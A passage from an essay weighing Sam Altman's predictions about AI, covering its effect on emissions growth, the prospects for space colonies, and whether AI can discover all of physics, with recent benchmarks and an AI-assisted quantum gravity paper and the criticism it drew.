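Emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If output rises by 25%, emissions per unit have to fall by 20%, to 100/125 of their former level, just to keep total emissions the same. Halving total emissions would then take a 60% cut per unit, instead of the 50% needed without growth. Altman expects much more prosperity than this. If output doubled, emissions per unit would have to halve before total emissions could start to fall.

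Economic growth stops affecting emissions only when emissions per unit of output reach zero. That possibility is the best argument for Altman's view that prosperity and a stable climate can go together. Until emissions reach zero, the growth he predicts makes the problem harder.

The 25% is an assumption rather than a forecast. Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence (AI) FAQs* explain that the simulator's default is no AI boost, because estimates vary widely. AI will add only 0.7% to American output over ten years according to one MIT study, but $17 trillion to $27 trillion a year worldwide according to McKinsey. The simulator also doesn't directly include climate solutions that AI might discover, although users can test them by changing other settings.

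The IEA is less worried about growth. It expects an AI boom to raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of the growth would come in rich countries and in services, which use relatively little energy. It also estimates that AI could save about 3% of the energy consumed by final users that year, but only if companies overcome the barriers to using it. On these figures, growth could cancel most or all of the saving. The IEA and the MIT researchers agree that policy will matter more than AI. Sterman thinks warming can still be kept below 2°C with a substantial carbon price and support for efficiency and renewables.

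Altman's prediction has no date, which is a bigger problem here than elsewhere because CO2 emitted during the wait keeps warming the planet. *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (Dotson, 2026) compares two simplified paths to zero emissions for the United States. Waiting for a breakthrough and then cutting fast leads to more than four times the emissions of starting now. The emissions from building AI are modest by comparison. A study reported in Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) found that a rapid rollout could add almost 3 billion tonnes before AI's emissions savings offset them, which is about 25 days of the world's emissions at the 2026 rate. The greater risk is that governments put off other measures because they expect AI to make them unnecessary.

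### A space colony

Altman does not say whether the colony he means is an outpost or a self-sustaining settlement. An outpost, like a research station in Antarctica, has a rotating crew and depends on supplies from home. A self-sustaining settlement would survive if supply ships stopped coming, so its people would have to make their own food, air, medicine and spare parts, and raise children there.

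No space colony exists in late 2026. Crews have lived on the International Space Station without a break since November 2000, but it orbits only about 400 kilometres up and regularly receives food and parts from Earth. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, and nobody has been to Mars. Altman has no interest in living there, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (2023).

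Distance makes life support much harder. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months, so a crew could wait more than two years for a replacement pump. Scientists used measurements from NASA's Curiosity rover to estimate that a return trip with 500 days on the surface would expose an astronaut to about one sievert of radiation, well above NASA's career limit of 0.6. Permanent settlers would receive more unless they lived under thick shielding. Reusable rockets have made launches cheaper, but a colony would need money for decades and would have no obvious product to sell.

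AI could help most with running an outpost. Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a crew with a failing air system or a sick colleague could not wait for instructions from Earth, but an AI on site could advise them at once. It could also design lighter equipment and direct robots that bury the living quarters under soil before anyone arrives. But even a much more intelligent AI could not quickly find out whether children grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, because that would take years of observation and parents willing to take the risk.

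## Whether AI can discover all of physics

"The discovery of all of physics" could mean finding the fundamental laws that all matter and forces obey. It could also mean doing every well-defined calculation within existing theories, or understanding every physical phenomenon, from turbulence to superconductivity. AI has made the most progress on calculations. By late 2026 the best models could do them about as well as leading experts, but no AI had found a new fundamental law.

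### Why the laws would not explain everything

Altman probably means the laws of physics, since he writes that deep learning can learn the rules behind any data. But someone who knew every law would still not understand every phenomenon. The physicist Philip Anderson explained why in "More Is Different" (*Science*, 1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that this doesn't mean anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that we need new concepts to understand.

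One of his examples is the shape of molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen flips from one side of the base to the other about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule points neither way, as the symmetry of the laws suggests. Sugar molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, which the laws treat almost exactly alike. But a sugar molecule is too big to flip, and living things make only one form. Nobody could predict that from the laws alone, because it depends on the molecule's size and on the history of life.

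Many systems are also too large to calculate directly from quantum laws. A full quantum description of 300 particles, each with only two possible states, takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore look for simpler descriptions, and finding them can take decades. In 1911 they discovered superconductivity, in which some cold materials carry current without resistance. They had the necessary quantum laws by the late 1920s but did not explain the effect until 1957, and they still have no agreed explanation for the high-temperature superconductors discovered in 1986.

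Anderson's argument shows that the work of finding such descriptions would remain after someone had found the laws, and that people who make new materials would keep adding to it. It does not show that AI would be bad at this work.

### Earlier predictions that physics was nearly finished

In 1894 Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Within 11 years physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck and Albert Einstein had begun quantum theory and relativity. Relativity later explained why Michelson had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887.

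Stephen Hawking made a similar prediction in a 1980 lecture, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?" He thought physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. He also thought computers might replace theoretical physicists, even if the field itself continued.

By 2002 Hawking had changed his mind. He compared physics to arithmetic, for which Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. The analogy does not prove that the laws have no end. The Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, has rules that fit in a few lines, yet no general method can determine whether any given pattern will eventually die out. The laws of physics could likewise be complete even if some questions about their consequences were unanswerable.

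Two failed predictions do not show that physics can never be finished. But Michelson based his prediction on the problems he knew of, and today's physicists know of a very large one. About 95% of the universe appears to be dark matter and dark energy, and nobody knows what either is.

### What AI has done in physics

In February 2026 an AI model proposed a new formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists work out how likely particles are to interact from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Textbook arguments suggested that one kind of gluon amplitude was zero at the simplest level of calculation. A team of five, two of them from OpenAI, showed that it is not zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains who did what:

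1. The human authors calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal version of GPT-5.2 spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it.
4. The authors checked the formula against a standard method for building up amplitudes and a rule for particles with very little energy.

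The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had been curious about these interactions for about 15 years, thought the problem especially well suited to AI because finding simple formulas in this field is fiddly. The formula is new, but it follows from the existing theory of gluons.

Two broader benchmarks from late 2026 appear to contradict each other. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 problems that experts had solved but not published. The problems had numerical answers that nobody could guess, and each agent ran once with web access and once without. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used 56 projects that 42 physicists had drawn from their own research. Agents had to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The benchmark covered 22 models in 26 configurations, and each configuration made three attempts at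 every project, or 168 attempts.

| | TheoPhysEval | FrontierPhysics |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort | Typically a day or less for a world expert | At least two weeks on the original project |
| What the agent gets | A precise question | A short brief, with no method given |
| What counts as a pass | The right numbers | The right numbers and a paper that meets every essential requirement |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 (98%) | 39 of 168 (23%) |
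| Best result | GPT-6 Astra, as above | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 46 of 168 (27%) |

GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems in TheoPhysEval without web access, and its answers cost less than $3 each on average. Its score had at first seemed lower. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), when the researchers asked the model where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the human answers. The experts checked and corrected their solutions. One of them, Andreas Karch, now gives the model one of his old papers each day and says it has comments on almost every one.

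Stricter marking explains only a small part of the gap between the benchmarks. If FrontierPhysics had required only the right numbers, GPT-6 Astra would have passed 39% of its attempts, still far below 98%. Marking errors do not explain the gap either. The physicists who reviewed an earlier run of the model found nine attempts that had been wrongly marked as failures, and correcting them raised its pass rate only from 15% to 20%.

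Most of the gap probably comes from how much of the work humans had done before the AI started. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone adapts a known technique to a new case. The experts had already chosen a question, made it precise and made sure it had an answer. In FrontierPhysics, the agents had to do much more of that themselves.

The models rarely failed for lack of physics knowledge. When You and colleagues reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failures, they found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% and poor physical intuition in 34%. A typical mistake was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check could not expose the error.

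GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem in TheoPhysEval, the one most like discovering a law. It had to find the equation that had produced a given curve, and none of the other models solved it either. One problem is little evidence, though, especially since this one depended partly on a play on words.

AI can also solve some problems that people have not. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems from the research literature, 36 of them in physics. Four AI judges rated GPT-6 Astra's answers and on average considered 14% of the problems solved. The two strictest judges each counted nine solutions, and the most generous counted 15. One problem concerned Linus Pauling's estimate of the disorder that remains in ice at very low temperatures. All four judges accepted the model's proof that the error in this kind of estimate shrinks as each site in a network gets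 more neighbours, however large the network is.

### Proving something about an equation

Some of the most famous results of 2026 concern equations that physicists already use. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Li and colleagues, the proof shows that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching unlimited speeds in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and its official statement allows such a force.

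No real fluid reaches infinite speed. The equations treat water as continuous, so they stop applying at the scale of molecules, well before any speed becomes infinite. The proof therefore shows a limit of the equations, but physicists already knew that water consists of molecules.

Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern description of the strong and weak nuclear forces, is a similar case. The prize problem is to prove that a mathematically rigorous quantum version of the theory exists and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, known as the mass gap. A Yam News report from November 2026 listed only the mass gap as still open. A proof of existence gives the theory a firmer mathematical basis, but physicists had been testing its predictions in accelerators for decades without one.

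A proof shows what follows from an equation, but to discover a law, physicists need observations to find out which equation nature follows.

### A quantum gravity paper written with AI

The most ambitious attempt so far to find a fundamental theory with AI's help appeared on 25 November 2026. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a theory of quantum gravity for empty space. Physicists seek such a theory to make gravity consistent with quantum mechanics. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

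Altman shared the paper and was grateful that OpenAI had people talented enough to solve such a major problem, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026).

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Physicists usually try to turn this into a quantum theory by fixing a background spacetime and treating gravity as small ripples on it, but the calculations then produce infinities that they cannot remove consistently. Chandrasekaran instead divides spacetime into regions bounded by cones of light, without fixing a background. He works out which data on the cones he can choose freely, turns those data into quantum variables, and then joins the regions together. This builds on existing research, such as *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, published in July 2026.

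As a test, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, to appear and disappear. He gets a finite answer, although the usual method of expanding in powers of the strength of gravity gives an infinite one. The sum of 1/(k(1 + Gk)) over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows how this can happen. If G is 0.001, the total is about 7.5. But expanding each term in powers of G before adding produces an infinity, because the first part of the total is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

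Chandrasekaran also reports that the theory gives the standard formula for black hole entropy and a known correction to it, as well as Einstein's equations at low energy with a first quantum correction.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026). He called the work a paper by a serious physicist that "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He thinks the classical part looks sound, but that the paper runs into old problems with turning a classical theory into a quantum one. For example, position times momentum equals momentum times position in classical physics, but the order matters in quantum physics, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories.

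Oppenheim suggests three quick checks for any theory of quantum gravity, and argues that this one fails them all:

- It should give the entropy of a black hole by counting the black hole's possible internal states. The paper uses an older, indirect argument instead.
- Its predictions should not depend on how anyone labels points in spacetime, a central principle of general relativity. The paper assumes this instead of proving it.
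- It should reduce to general relativity at everyday scales. The paper's argument for this relies on an energy operator that it never constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each one. They listed 21, and judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, assumed six away and did not mention the other seven. The count is weaker evidence than Oppenheim's own arguments, because the obstacles are not equally important and he had not checked every detail of the agents' work. He also has a competing theory, in which gravity is not quantum.

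But Chandrasekaran concedes some of the same points. A revised version of the paper leaves open whether its principles pick out a single quantum theory, and whether he would get the same result if he turned gravity into a quantum theory before solving its equations. He has not yet calculated how two gravitons scatter off each other, which he calls an important test.

Geoff Penington, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised what may be the most serious objection. 新智元 reports that, as far as he could tell, every part of the basic construction would work equally well for certain simpler theories. Physicists do not believe those theories exist at arbitrarily small distances, so a method that seems to work for them probably misses whatever makes them fail. After discussing the paper with Claude, the physics blogger at atdotde also concluded that important issues remain (*Quantum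 Gravity Solved?*, 2026).

The paper shows that AI can help a physicist produce an 83-page theory in months, but not that the theory is right. Oppenheim points out that physicists have no equivalent of the computer checks that can confirm a mathematical proof.

### Whether experiments will hold AI back

Even a consistent theory of quantum gravity might not describe nature. 4gravitons' *Why Quantum Gravity Is Controversial* (2024) notes that physicists already have several candidates, including string theory, loop quantum gravity and asymptotic safety. 新智元 reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said, about Chandrasekaran's paper, that a paper cannot prove that its theory describes nature. That takes experiments, which more intelligence does not directly supply.

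A direct test of quantum gravity is far out of reach. Its effects should be clear at about 10^19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the Planck energy. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 10^4 GeV, which is too low by a factor of about 10^15. The energy of a circular collider grows with its size, and this one is 27 kilometres around. With the same magnets, a collider that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,500 light years around.

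Indirect tests can sometimes get past this limit. Some theories predict that high-energy light travels slightly slower than other light, by a fraction roughly equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. For a 31 GeV particle of light, that fraction is less than three parts in 10^18, but over a journey of seven billion years the delay would add up to about a second. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected such a particle less than a second after the start of the burst that produced it, which narrowly ruled out a delay of that size. The long distance made the effect large enough to test without a larger collider.

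Physicists have also proposed a laboratory test with two tiny masses, each in a quantum superposition of two places. If gravity alone linked their quantum states, it could not be purely classical, and Oppenheim's theory would be wrong. But string theory and loop quantum gravity both predict the link, so physicists could not use the experiment to decide between them.

AI could help by finding more tests of this kind. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari reported that an AI search had found 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that outperformed the best human designs in simulations. AI might also find predictions that physicists could check against data they already have. This is the best reason to think the shortage of experiments will delay AI less than the size of the gap suggests.

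But someone still has to build the detectors. The Large Hadron Collider took 15 years from approval to its first collisions, and physicists waited 48 years to confirm the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Better designs could shorten such waits, but some effects may be too weak for any practical instrument to detect.

A theory that passed every available test might still be replaced later. Newton's law of gravity had lasted more than 170 years when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit it, and Einstein later explained the difference with a new theory, general relativity. If AI produced a theory that explained every known observation, physicists would have good reason to accept it, but no experiment could show that they had found all the laws.
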